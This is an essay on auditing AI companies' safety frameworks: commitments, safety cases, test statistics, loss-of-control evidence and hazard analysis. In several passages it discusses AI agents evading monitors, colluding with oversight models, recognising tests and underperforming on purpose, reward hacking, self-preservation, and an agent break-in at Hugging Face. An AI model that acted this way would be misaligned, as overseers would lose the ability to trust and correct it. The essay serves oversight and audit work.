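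They found that the framework requests some evaluation in three of the 24 categories: cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities, and governance failure. In three more, including AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, it requests some research. It merely allows evaluation in the other 18, which include multi-agent risks. OpenAI may therefore study what goes wrong when agents interact, but the framework does not request it.

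The two entries that matter most for agents are both a little harsh. The framework lists "colluding with oversight models" among the behaviors OpenAI will research, which covers at least one multi-agent failure, though not errors that spread from agent to agent. The framework also goes beyond research on the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, because the disputed cybersecurity entry requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment.

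The 21 categories without requested evaluation should not be counted as 21 failures. The repository includes toxic content and environmental harm, while OpenAI limits this framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Coggins and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucinations and jailbreaks outside the framework.

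The tables of decision-makers are more revealing. For the chief executive, the study codes five clauses:

- appointing the advisory group's members (requests)
- deciding how much money and staff the work gets (requests)
- making decisions without the advisory group (allows)
- rejecting its recommendations (allows), with oversight from the board's committee (requests)
- dropping the "low" and "medium" risk levels from the framework (encourages deployment of models at the Medium level)

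For the board, both coded clauses are requests. The committee can review decisions and ask for reports, and the board "may reverse a decision" where necessary. For the advisory group, the framework requests quick evaluations and recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". It requests further safeguards when a model reaches High or Critical capability and discourages them at Medium. It also refuses to let the group block the chief executive and states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

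Coggins and colleagues conclude from this that the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of risks and demands none, that it encourages the deployment of models with Medium capability for severe harm, and that it allows the chief executive to deploy even more dangerous models, especially if competitors do so. The point about competitors refers to a clause on matching other developers. They also question the independence of the board's committee because the chief executive co-leads it. Their evidence is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, so an auditor would need to check whether its membership has changed since.

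### Whether a PDF can demand anything

The finding that the framework demands nothing follows largely from the definitions. Coggins and colleagues define a demand as something that people cannot work around, and they stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". No voluntary policy could pass that test. Even a promise by OpenAI to delete any model that failed a single safety evaluation would count as a request, because it would still be in a PDF. Auditors mainly want to distinguish strict policies from lax ones, and they can't do that with this finding.

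The study also applies the definition inconsistently. It treats "refuse" and "demand" as the two verbs that people cannot work around, yet it codes the filibuster clause as a refusal. If a document cannot compel the chief executive, it cannot restrain the advisory group either. The group is restrained by the chief executive's authority over it, which could equally back the framework's instructions to ordinary staff.

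In a 2015 post, Davis defined a demand more loosely, as making use of the object conditional on something, and wrote that "even demands can be rebuffed", as when people jailbreak an iPhone. By this definition, the rule that High-capability models "must have safeguards" before deployment is a demand, at least on the teams that want to launch them. It may be closer to a request for a chief executive who can overrule everyone involved. The conditions half of the method is meant to handle this difference, but the study makes little use of it. The study separates three decision-makers at the top but does not grade what any of them know, can do or have the standing to do, and it leaves out engineers.

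A statement can also become more or less binding without any change in its wording. California's law took effect in January 2026, and a large developer that ignores a "must" in its own framework now risks a penalty. Coggins and colleagues say they did not systematically analyze the regulatory environment, and their verdict was more defensible in September 2025 than it would be now.

The choice of clauses is also a weakness. The three tables of decision-makers cover ten distinct clauses, with no rule given for selecting them. They omit "must have safeguards" and "halt further development", arguably the firmest words in the document. Because the title says that the framework does not guarantee *any* mitigation, the tables should have included those sentences, even if the coders would have graded them as requests. The study does not report how many people did the coding or how often they agreed.

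"Encourages" also seems too strong for models at the Medium level, and "allows" fits both versions of OpenAI's policy better. OpenAI said it removed the Medium label because it had no operational role. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the previous version as requiring mitigation only for models above Medium, so OpenAI could already deploy models at that level.

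The account of who can overrule whom still holds, because anyone can check it against the text and it doesn't depend on what a PDF can do. The advisory group recommends, the chief executive decides, and the board may step in afterward. This affects how even the firmest commitments should be read. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a High-capability model, but the chief executive, who may want to launch it, makes the final decision on whether they are sufficient.

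The idea of grading a rule separately for each person it affects is also worth keeping. A simple fix is to record both how firm each commitment's wording is, assuming the company takes it seriously, and who could act if the company ignored it (nobody, the board or a regulator). The rule on safeguards would then score as firm, and the board and California's attorney general could act if the company ignored it. The promise to bring in outside testers would score as discretionary, and enforcement would hardly matter because there is so little to enforce.

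### Starting from practices or from claims

Auditors can also start from a list of good practices and look for each one in the company's documents. The best-known early example dates from October 2023, before most companies had a safety framework. Ahead of an international summit on AI safety, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out 42 practices in nine categories. Six companies released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues describe how 15 researchers compared those policies with the 42 practices.

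A company earned two points for each practice it met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure, up to a maximum of 84. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had published a policy for scaling up safeguards as its models improved, and most of the others lost points for not having published one.

Out of 84 points, OpenAI scored one fewer than the two companies just above it. One reviewer changing one "maybe" to "meets" would have closed the gap. "Maybe" also combines two different problems, since a company might get it by firmly promising half of a practice or vaguely promising all of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues noticed a similar problem in the standard. Every company met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which they suggested the government might have written too broadly. SaferAI's later ratings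 address vague promises more directly by giving lower marks for discretionary language.

The 2023 review published its scoring spreadsheet, so readers who disagreed with a score could change it and see the effect on the totals. Few later audits have made it as easy for readers to test their own scores.

Claims need different treatment from commitments because an auditor has to judge whether the evidence supports them. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, read eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta with this question in mind. The exact wording of a claim matters. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it applied the stronger protections despite this uncertainty. An auditor who shortened this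 to "crossed the threshold" or "did not cross it" would lose the reasoning behind the decision.

Two weeks later, Samadi turned the approach into a scoring scheme. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, distinguishes nine types of claim, such as a claim that a model cannot do something or that a safeguard works. The auditor scores each claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories whose weights add up to 100:

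| Category | Weight | Score in Samadi's example |
|---|---|---|
| What the claim covers | 10 | 3 |
| How the harm would happen | 12 | 2 |
| Evidence about the model's abilities | 14 | 2 |
| Threshold and what follows from it | 12 | 3 |
| Safeguards and remaining risk | 18 | 2 |
| Who judges and who can object | 12 | 3 |
| Openness about gaps and redactions | 10 | 3 |
| Monitoring and revision | 12 | 2 |

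The example is OpenAI's promise to publish information about its tests for major deployments. Dividing each score by four, multiplying it by its weight, and adding up the results gives a total of 61 out of 100. The total has a separate label for confidence in the evidence, which here is "Medium".

The scheme's best feature is that it scores reasoning and evidence separately. A company can explain its reasoning well while disclosing none of the evidence, and a combined score would hide that. Samadi also warns that a well-documented model may still be dangerous, and that a company could game the scheme by mentioning all eight categories.

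The worked example is less convincing. Samadi gives the passage 3 out of 4 for both threshold and governance, largely because of what the surrounding framework contains. A stricter reader who took one point off each would score it 55. The confidence label also looks generous. Samadi defines confidence as "Low" when a claim depends mainly on evidence that is redacted, unspecified or in the future tense, which seems to describe a promise to publish results later.

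### How far two readers agree

One reader gave a grade of 61 and another gave 55, so a second auditor might not reach the same verdicts using any of the methods described so far. Alaga and colleagues warn that many criteria for judging safety frameworks are hard to measure objectively, which could lead to inconsistent scores. Two people can check for this by coding the same statements separately and comparing their results.

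Suppose two coders label 100 statements as firm or discretionary. They agree that 30 are firm and 50 are discretionary. They disagree on the other 20, with each coder calling ten firm and ten discretionary. Their raw agreement is 80 out of 100, or 0.80.

Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Each coder called 40% of the statements firm and 60% discretionary. If they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "firm" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and "discretionary" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

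kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Under one common rule of thumb, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" agreement. The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 100 statements, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.75.

How much the coders' disagreement matters depends on what the auditor publishes. Both coders would report that 40% of the policy's statements are firm, so that figure would look perfectly reliable. The verdicts on individual statements are much less reliable, because each coder called 40 statements firm and the other called ten of those discretionary. A company that objected to a particular verdict would have a decent chance of finding a careful reader who agreed with it. An honest auditor would report that between 30 and 50 of the statements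 are firm, and that both coders called the same 30 firm.

Raw agreement can overstate reliability even more when one label is rare. Suppose the coders agree that 88 statements are discretionary and two are firm, but disagree on the other ten, with each coder calling five of them firm. Raw agreement rises to 0.90, but chance agreement is now about 0.87 and kappa falls to 0.23. The coders agree mostly because nearly every statement is discretionary, and they often disagree about which few are firm. An audit should report both raw agreement and kappa, along with the full table of counts.

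The coders need to work from the same list of statements. If one splits OpenAI's sentence about breaches into three commitments and the other splits it into two, their labels can't be matched one to one. They should agree on the list first, then label the statements separately using written rules, and calculate kappa before discussing their labels. Afterward they can discuss the statements they labeled differently, much as graders revise their marks after a workshop in the Delphi studies that Alaga and colleagues suggest. Agreement reached in that discussion should not count toward kappa, because that agreement doesn't show what two independent readers would conclude.

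High agreement doesn't prove that the coders are right, since two people trained on the same rules can make the same mistake. Disagreement sometimes comes from ambiguity in the policy itself. OpenAI and the Midas Project read the same table and reached opposite conclusions about when a safeguard applied, and two coders might well have disagreed in the same way. The auditor should label such a statement "disputed" and publish both readings, because a company that can choose between them after the fact is less tightly bound than it would be under either one.

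## Judging whether a statement is adequate when the hazard is poorly understood

Two coders can agree that a statement is a firm commitment without knowing whether keeping it would protect anyone. In industries with long safety records, an auditor can find out by estimating the residual risk (the risk that remains once safeguards are in place) and comparing it with a stated tolerance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

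Engineers can work to such limits because they can break an accident into steps, such as a pump failing, its backup failing and an operator missing the alarm. Records show roughly how often each step happens, and engineers combine those rates to get the risk of the whole sequence. For loss of control, the ingredients of that calculation are missing:

- Experts do not agree on the steps. Bengio and colleagues report disagreement about which abilities a system would need, and at what level. *The Loss of Control Playbook* found no common, usable definition of the term, either in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries (*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) is a research report on the subject).
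- There is no record of catastrophic cases from which to calculate rates.
- Nobody has a mature measure of a model's tendencies. A test can establish that a model is able to disable a monitor, but whether it would do so in ordinary work depends on its goals, its instructions and its surroundings.

Multiplying guesses does not produce a reliable estimate of risk. Suppose a company estimates that its agents try to evade oversight in one session out of 10,000, and that each of two monitors misses one attempt in 100. If the monitors fail independently, an attempt gets past both in one session out of 100 million. If they are copies of the same model and always miss the same attempts, the figure is one in a million. The estimate changes a hundredfold depending on whether the monitors fail independently, which the company may never have tested.

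Developers mostly use capability thresholds in place of risk limits. Ziosi and colleagues object that a threshold mainly captures whether harm is possible and often leaves out the circumstances that make harm more or less likely. A model with a company's cloud passwords is more dangerous than the same model without them, even though its capabilities are identical.

### Tolerances, practicable effort and precaution

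One response to a poorly understood hazard is to insist on a number anyway. Campos and colleagues want each company to state the largest risk it will accept, and the EU code adds a safety margin. For example, the company described earlier tolerated one undetected break-in a month, so its monitors had to catch 99.97% of attempts. If it distrusts its tests enough to apply a tenfold margin, it must aim for one undetected break-in every ten months, which raises the required detection rate to about 99.997%. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' frameworks often omit such margins.

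A made-up number can look like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Stelling and colleagues, who scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance, reply that a company operates with some tolerance whether or not it writes one down. This seems right, because a tolerance is a choice, not a measurement. A company doesn't need accident data to say what chance of a thousand deaths it would accept. If it lacks that data, it can be excused for estimating the risk poorly, but not for leaving out the limit.

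A long-established alternative in safety engineering requires companies to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". It distinguishes intolerable risks, risks that a company must reduce where it reasonably can, and risks low enough to accept. An auditor can use part of this standard without knowing how large the risk is. For example, if a company already records what its agents do, protecting those records from tampering probably costs little, so a policy that doesn't require it is hard to defend.

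However, the company usually judges what is practicable, and competition gives it a reason to find safeguards too expensive. A risk could also remain intolerable after the company has done everything practicable. Nuclear regulators address this by setting an upper limit on risk, which again requires a number. The standard is therefore more useful for identifying inadequate statements than for confirming that a statement is adequate.

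Precaution puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an agent is not deployed if evidence is missing. Katja Grace's *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. Grace, a researcher, also doubts that a society that stopped AI development would forget to restart it. Precaution has some support inside the industry. In September 2026, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow down. A month earlier, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

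A strict precautionary rule may require evidence that nobody can responsibly collect. For example, researchers can't let a model try to escape from real systems to see whether it succeeds. The rule could therefore become a permanent ban that nobody decided on, though some supporters would accept that. A milder version restricts what the model can reach. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a deployment that affect the danger: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can access, and what it has permission to do. Under this version, a developer could let an agent with little safety evidence summarize documents but not manage servers.

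### Safety cases, peers and process

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this agent will not copy customer data out of the company". It then breaks the claim into parts: the agent cannot reach outside networks, monitors catch attempts to get around that barrier, and staff respond before the data is gone. Each part needs evidence, and a critic can challenge any part. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the method because an explicit argument is easier to check and developers can adapt it as models and safeguards change. It also says that safety cases for future systems will probably need major research breakthroughs.

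Safety engineers also have doubts about safety cases for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that these cases depart from many of the basic methods of safety engineering, which makes them less useful. Ziosi and colleagues add that safety cases were designed for mature technology and cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of.

The most practical objections come from *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a research group. Westover considers a system in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. A halt tied to deployment could come too late, because thieves can steal a model or the recipe for it before deployment. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors under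 heavy pressure to let development continue would probably approve weak arguments. Westover also warns that a halt could last too long and let an adversary get ahead.

If no compelling safety case is possible for a dangerous model, an honest reviewer should reject every one submitted, and the safety case standard would have the same effect as precaution. Westover worries that reviewers won't be that honest. So the auditor should examine who can reject the argument, and what they would lose by rejecting it, as closely as the argument itself.

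Companies can also measure themselves against each other. The EU code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as one at the forefront of research and practice that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). European transport regulation has a similar rule, known by the French acronym GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

The rule makes sense for railways because existing trains have a safety record. AI developers have no comparable baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that they compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk could be about 2.6 times as high after ten further releases, even though each one passed its comparison. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's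 comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids this drift. Matching competitors is still a useful minimum, since a company can hardly call a safeguard impracticable when a rival already uses it.

When nobody can judge the outcome, an auditor can still judge the process by checking whether the company has a duty to look for unknown risks, to stop when it finds a serious one, and to review its rules. The state laws tend to take this approach. But a company can follow excellent procedures and still release something dangerous. The process has to be able to change the company's decision, which requires that the company can afford to stop. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause in training. It later dropped the promise, a change that Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticize in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*.

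### The charge of unjustified confidence

That essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though its authors do not speak for the whole institute. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated December 2023 to March 2025. They mainly argue that the companies list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and write as if the remaining risk were small enough to ignore.

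Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A good framework would help a company avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid those it can't yet detect. They found that most frameworks attempted the first, some touched on the second, and the third was largely absent. The petroleum industry, by contrast, has procedures for investigating accidents and near misses that turn unknown risks into documented ones.

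Their clearest example is Anthropic, which said it would make a compelling case that none of the threats it had not evaluated posed a substantial risk. But it also left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. Leaving it out would have been consistent with the first statement if Anthropic had argued that the risk was small, but a poor understanding of a risk is not evidence that it is small.

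Collman and colleagues also insert words they think the companies left out. Google described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", and they change this to models that Google *assesses* to pose such risks. The change matters because a test can miss abilities that users later draw out, so a result below the threshold does not prove that the model is below it. Auditors can do the same by adding "as far as we know" to a commitment. If that makes the commitment noticeably less reassuring, they should ask what the company will do when it doesn't know.

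The essay's request for numbers covering every source of risk, including unknown ones, is less convincing. An estimate for dangers that nobody has imagined would mostly reflect the temperament of whoever made it. Collman and colleagues answer that sound engineering requires a number even when it is a guess, and that NASA publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds that would prompt a halt. But AI developers lack the kind of mechanical understanding of their systems that NASA can draw on for its rockets.

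They also think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligent AI with today's understanding, so few frameworks could satisfy them. Their main point does not depend on that belief. A policy that covers only the hazards on its list, with no default for anything else, assumes the list is complete.

### The dispute over loss of control

The amount of protection needed also depends on how likely loss of control is. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think outcomes as severe as human extinction are plausible. Others believe AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

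*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) evaluates 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use.

They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six properties: strategic deception, reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well), agency, persuasion, self-preservation and learning the wrong goal from training. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two available studies conflicted, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall.

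Uuk and colleagues use the label to describe the strength and direction of the evidence. They give no probability, so the label does not mean "unlikely". No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. They also warn that their evidence covers systems only up to mid-2025.

The rating for situational awareness seems to conflict with Bengio and colleagues, who reported in February 2026 that models regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Part of the difference is that Uuk and colleagues asked whether models have real self-knowledge or have memorized facts about themselves. An auditor only needs to know whether a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, not why. The rating is also fragile, because more generous scoring could move it to "weakly plausible" and stricter scoring would make it "highly implausible".

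Bengio and colleagues concluded that systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not strongly enough to enable loss of control. They thought agents could not yet operate autonomously for long enough. That judgment quickly became dated. By August, OpenAI was citing the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of growing risk, along with preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

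The break-in helps fill the largest gap Uuk and colleagues found, because it happened on real systems, but it falls well short of the worst scenarios. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale that runs from "deviation", where harm is limited and can be interrupted, to "strict" loss of control, where harm is severe and very hard to interrupt. People stopped the agents at Hugging Face, so the incident is evidence that agents can get past controls, but not that humans would be unable to regain control.

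Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about measurement in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored each model on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, using 29 tasks that cover 13 narrower traits. They multiplied the three scores because they think serious danger requires all three. They then ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases, counting a failure only if the model completed the harmful objective and a monitor missed it.

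The combined score correlated at 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, but with only 13 models, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.95. For individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. Huang and colleagues built the scenarios from the same traits that go into the score, so some agreement was likely from the start. The method looks promising for deciding which of two models needs closer watching, but it can't yet establish that either is within a risk tolerance.

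An auditor can judge a statement without resolving this dispute. There is enough evidence that a policy should address the hazard, but not enough to estimate it precisely. A statement is inadequate if its protections depend on one side being right and the company doesn't say which side it has assumed.

### What a clean test can establish

Developers often support a claim of safety by reporting that a model did nothing dangerous in a large number of tests. Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of sessions and each test is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

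(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to sets of test prompts for AI models, including sets of 520 and 2,100. The other rows in this table extend the calculation to an agent that handles 100,000 sessions a day:

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible |
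|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | About 570 a day |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | About 140 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 100 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 1 a day |
| 9,000,000 | 0.00003% | About 1 a month |

The agent might never fail, but 3,000 clean tests cannot rule out 100 failures a day. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the kind of failure, since badly formatted spreadsheets would be a nuisance but attempted break-ins would be a disaster.

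Testing alone cannot establish that an aircraft meets the aviation limit, because the tests would have to run without a failure for about three billion flight hours, or more than 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers instead rely on their understanding of the parts and how they fail. No such understanding exists for loss of control over AI agents.

The choice of formula also matters. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with a more cautious formula, Hoeffding's inequality, and warns that developers might have to abandon models that are safe enough. For 3,000 clean tests, that formula gives an upper bound of about 2.2%, more than twenty times the figure from the rule of three. Part of the objection to numerical standards therefore comes from using a loose formula, and a policy can reduce the problem by specifying a tighter one in advance.

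All these figures are valid only if the tests are independent, which they often aren't. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at how developers report results of zero or near zero. One result from OpenAI came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks that the model could try 30 times, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 tasks repeated 30 times, and the agent does much the same thing on every repeat, the company has in effect run only 100 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises to about 3%, or 3,000 failures a day.

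The bound is even weaker when conditions change, because it covers only the conditions the company tested. An agent that behaves well in ten-minute test sessions may run for three days in deployment, or gain a new tool after the tests end. Attackers also look for the rare instruction that makes the agent fail and use it repeatedly, so the average failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to what they can achieve. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to tasks with many steps and states the assumptions beside each result, a practice developers could easily copy.

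Some models also recognize tests. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which some models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities when told that a high score would bring restrictions. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of its 3,000 tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it believes its actions are real, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, or up to 1,000 failures a day. If it recognizes every test, the clean result provides no bound on its behavior in real use. The developer usually doesn't know how many of the tests the model recognizes.

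When a policy relies on tests that found no problems, an auditor needs more information than the reported 0% rate. The auditor should ask how many tests there were, how many distinct situations they covered, how closely they resembled the deployment, and how the company checked whether the model recognized that it was being tested.

### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases in training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

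The details appear in 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account on a Chinese financial news site. A safety case should cover three layers of protection:

- Alignment training: OpenAI reviews its training data, repairs flawed exercises that reward cheating, and tracks whether the model notices tests and changes its behavior.
- Containment: the company secures both the isolated environment in which the model runs and the systems that host it, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores tamper-proof records of what agents do.
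- Monitoring: detectors should catch known kinds of misbehavior, and a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a set deadline.

Another member of the team then writes a dissent report on any flaws in the safety case, with an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see the safety case, and auditors are to get enough access to check it. If a new problem could invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run at once. After a serious incident, it should publish its findings and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

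The dissent report partly answers Collman and colleagues, since someone is now assigned to assume that the team has missed something. The automatic pause is probably the best idea in the guidelines. Under the monitoring system OpenAI described in August, an agent could keep running while staff investigated an alert. Under the new rule, the work stops if nobody answers a priority alert.

The proposal also does not resolve Westover's main worry. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and may have a stake in finishing the run, and none of these steps establishes how much risk is too much. An auditor would also want to know whether the chief executive, who has the final say under the Preparedness Framework, can overrule a veto. OpenAI describes the guidelines as initial and expects them to change, so the auditor should treat them as evidence of intended practice, not as firm commitments, until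 they appear in a framework.

### Six tests for a single statement

None of these standards is enough by itself to judge whether a statement is adequate, but each provides something to look for. The tests below combine them, and nobody has yet shown that policies that pass lead to fewer accidents.

1. Named assumption: the statement identifies what has to be true for the safeguard to work, such as that tests reveal how the agent will behave in real use.
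2. Observable trigger: the duty begins with an event that people can see and date. An agent requesting an administrator's password qualifies, but "significant risk" does not.
3. Default when evidence is missing: the statement specifies what happens if the tests are late, inconclusive or impossible.
4. Person able to stop: a named role can halt the activity without asking anyone who would lose by it.
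5. Response faster than the harm: detection, decision and shutdown together take less time than the agent needs to do the damage.
6. Review date: the company has to reconsider the statement by a fixed date, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The fifth test is the easiest to get wrong because companies may report only part of the delay. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from November, OpenAI has a mechanism for research computing jobs that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Those 35 seconds start only when someone or something gives the order. If OpenAI still used its August targets for alerts and investigation, an agent could run for about an hour before then. An agent that needs ten minutes to copy a database would have finished long before the order came. The same report describes a better arrangement for one hazard,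 in which the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a good candidate for rewriting. Its processes for assessing and reducing risk apply to models that the company has released to outsiders. For internal use, they apply only "in some cases", and only to risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A reader can't tell which cases those are. Here is a version that passes all six tests, with invented details:

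> Our tests may not reveal that a model will evade oversight. We will therefore complete the risk assessment in this framework before any employee runs a new model as an agent. The model will have no internet access and no ability to change our code until the head of safety signs the assessment, and again whenever the assessment is more than 90 days old. If an agent tries to alter its logs, monitors or permissions, software will block the change and suspend the agent. The safety officer on duty can stop all internal use of the model without anyone's approval. We will review this rule by 31 March 2027, and after any incident in which an agent gets past a control.

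| Test | OpenAI's sentence | Rewritten statement |
|---|---|---|
| Named assumption | None | Tests may miss a tendency to evade oversight |
| Observable trigger | "In some cases" | An employee runs a new model as an agent, or an agent tries to alter a control |
| Default when evidence is missing | None | No internet access and no changes to code |
| Person able to stop | None | The safety officer on duty |
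| Response faster than the harm | None | Software blocks the change before it takes effect |
| Review date | None | 31 March 2027, or sooner after an incident |

Other passages in OpenAI's framework may fill some of these gaps, so an auditor would check them before recording a failure. The rewritten version would also have a drawback for the company, because staff could not use a new model to change code until the assessment was complete.

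The statement still has a gap, because an agent might evade oversight without touching its logs, monitors or permissions, for instance by describing harmful work so that the monitors classify it as routine. The software would block nothing, and the safety officer would have no reason to act. The limits on access would contain the damage at first because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but they end when the head of safety signs the assessment. The head of safety would be relying on the same tests that, according to the statement, may be wrong, so a cautious company would keep some of the limits in place after the assessment.

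## Finding what the policy leaves out

The methods so far all start from the text of a policy, so they cannot identify what it omits. The list of eight hazards helps a little, because an auditor can use it to notice, for instance, that a policy doesn't cover collusion between agents. But a policy could cover all eight hazards without naming anyone who has the power to shut an agent down. To notice that, the auditor needs some idea of what a complete set of controls would contain.

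Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries use hazard analysis to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three hazard analysis methods, STECA, STPA and FRAM, to a generic AI developer whose staff use coding agents internally. They based this developer on public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and others. They looked for ways that people at the company could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

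They assumed a developer that takes precautions. It logs and monitors what agents do, has people review code before it goes into use, runs at least some agents in sandboxes (restricted environments that limit what an agent can reach), and gives staff a way to report worrying behavior.

### Safety as a control loop

STECA and STPA both come from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who treats accidents as failures of control. Control requires a loop in which a controller, either a person or a machine, acts on a process to keep it safe and receives feedback on its state. The controller relies on an internal picture of the process, which can be wrong. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software registered a landing and shut off the engines while the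 spacecraft was still 40 meters above the surface.

An auditor can use the loop to check a policy for four things: who acts, what they do, what they act on, and how they find out whether it worked. If one is missing, the auditor can notice the gap even if every sentence in the policy is fine.

Fleming and Leveson developed STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) for air traffic systems that existed only as written plans. The analyst identifies which part of a control loop each passage of the plan describes. The analyst then checks whether someone is responsible for preventing each hazard and has no conflicting duties, whether each loop is complete, and whether controllers of the same process could issue contradictory commands.

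One plan Fleming and Leveson analyzed asked air traffic controllers to keep aircraft on their assigned paths and also to keep them apart. Both duties are sensible, but they conflict if an assigned path leads toward another aircraft. Fleming and Leveson therefore added a requirement that separation comes first. An earlier safety assessment of the same plan, done by the standard method, had given the cause of one ground-control hazard as "Human error". The inventors of STECA chose this comparison, so it probably favors their method, but "human error" is still too vague to show how the plan should be rewritten.

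### Reading frameworks as a plan of who controls what

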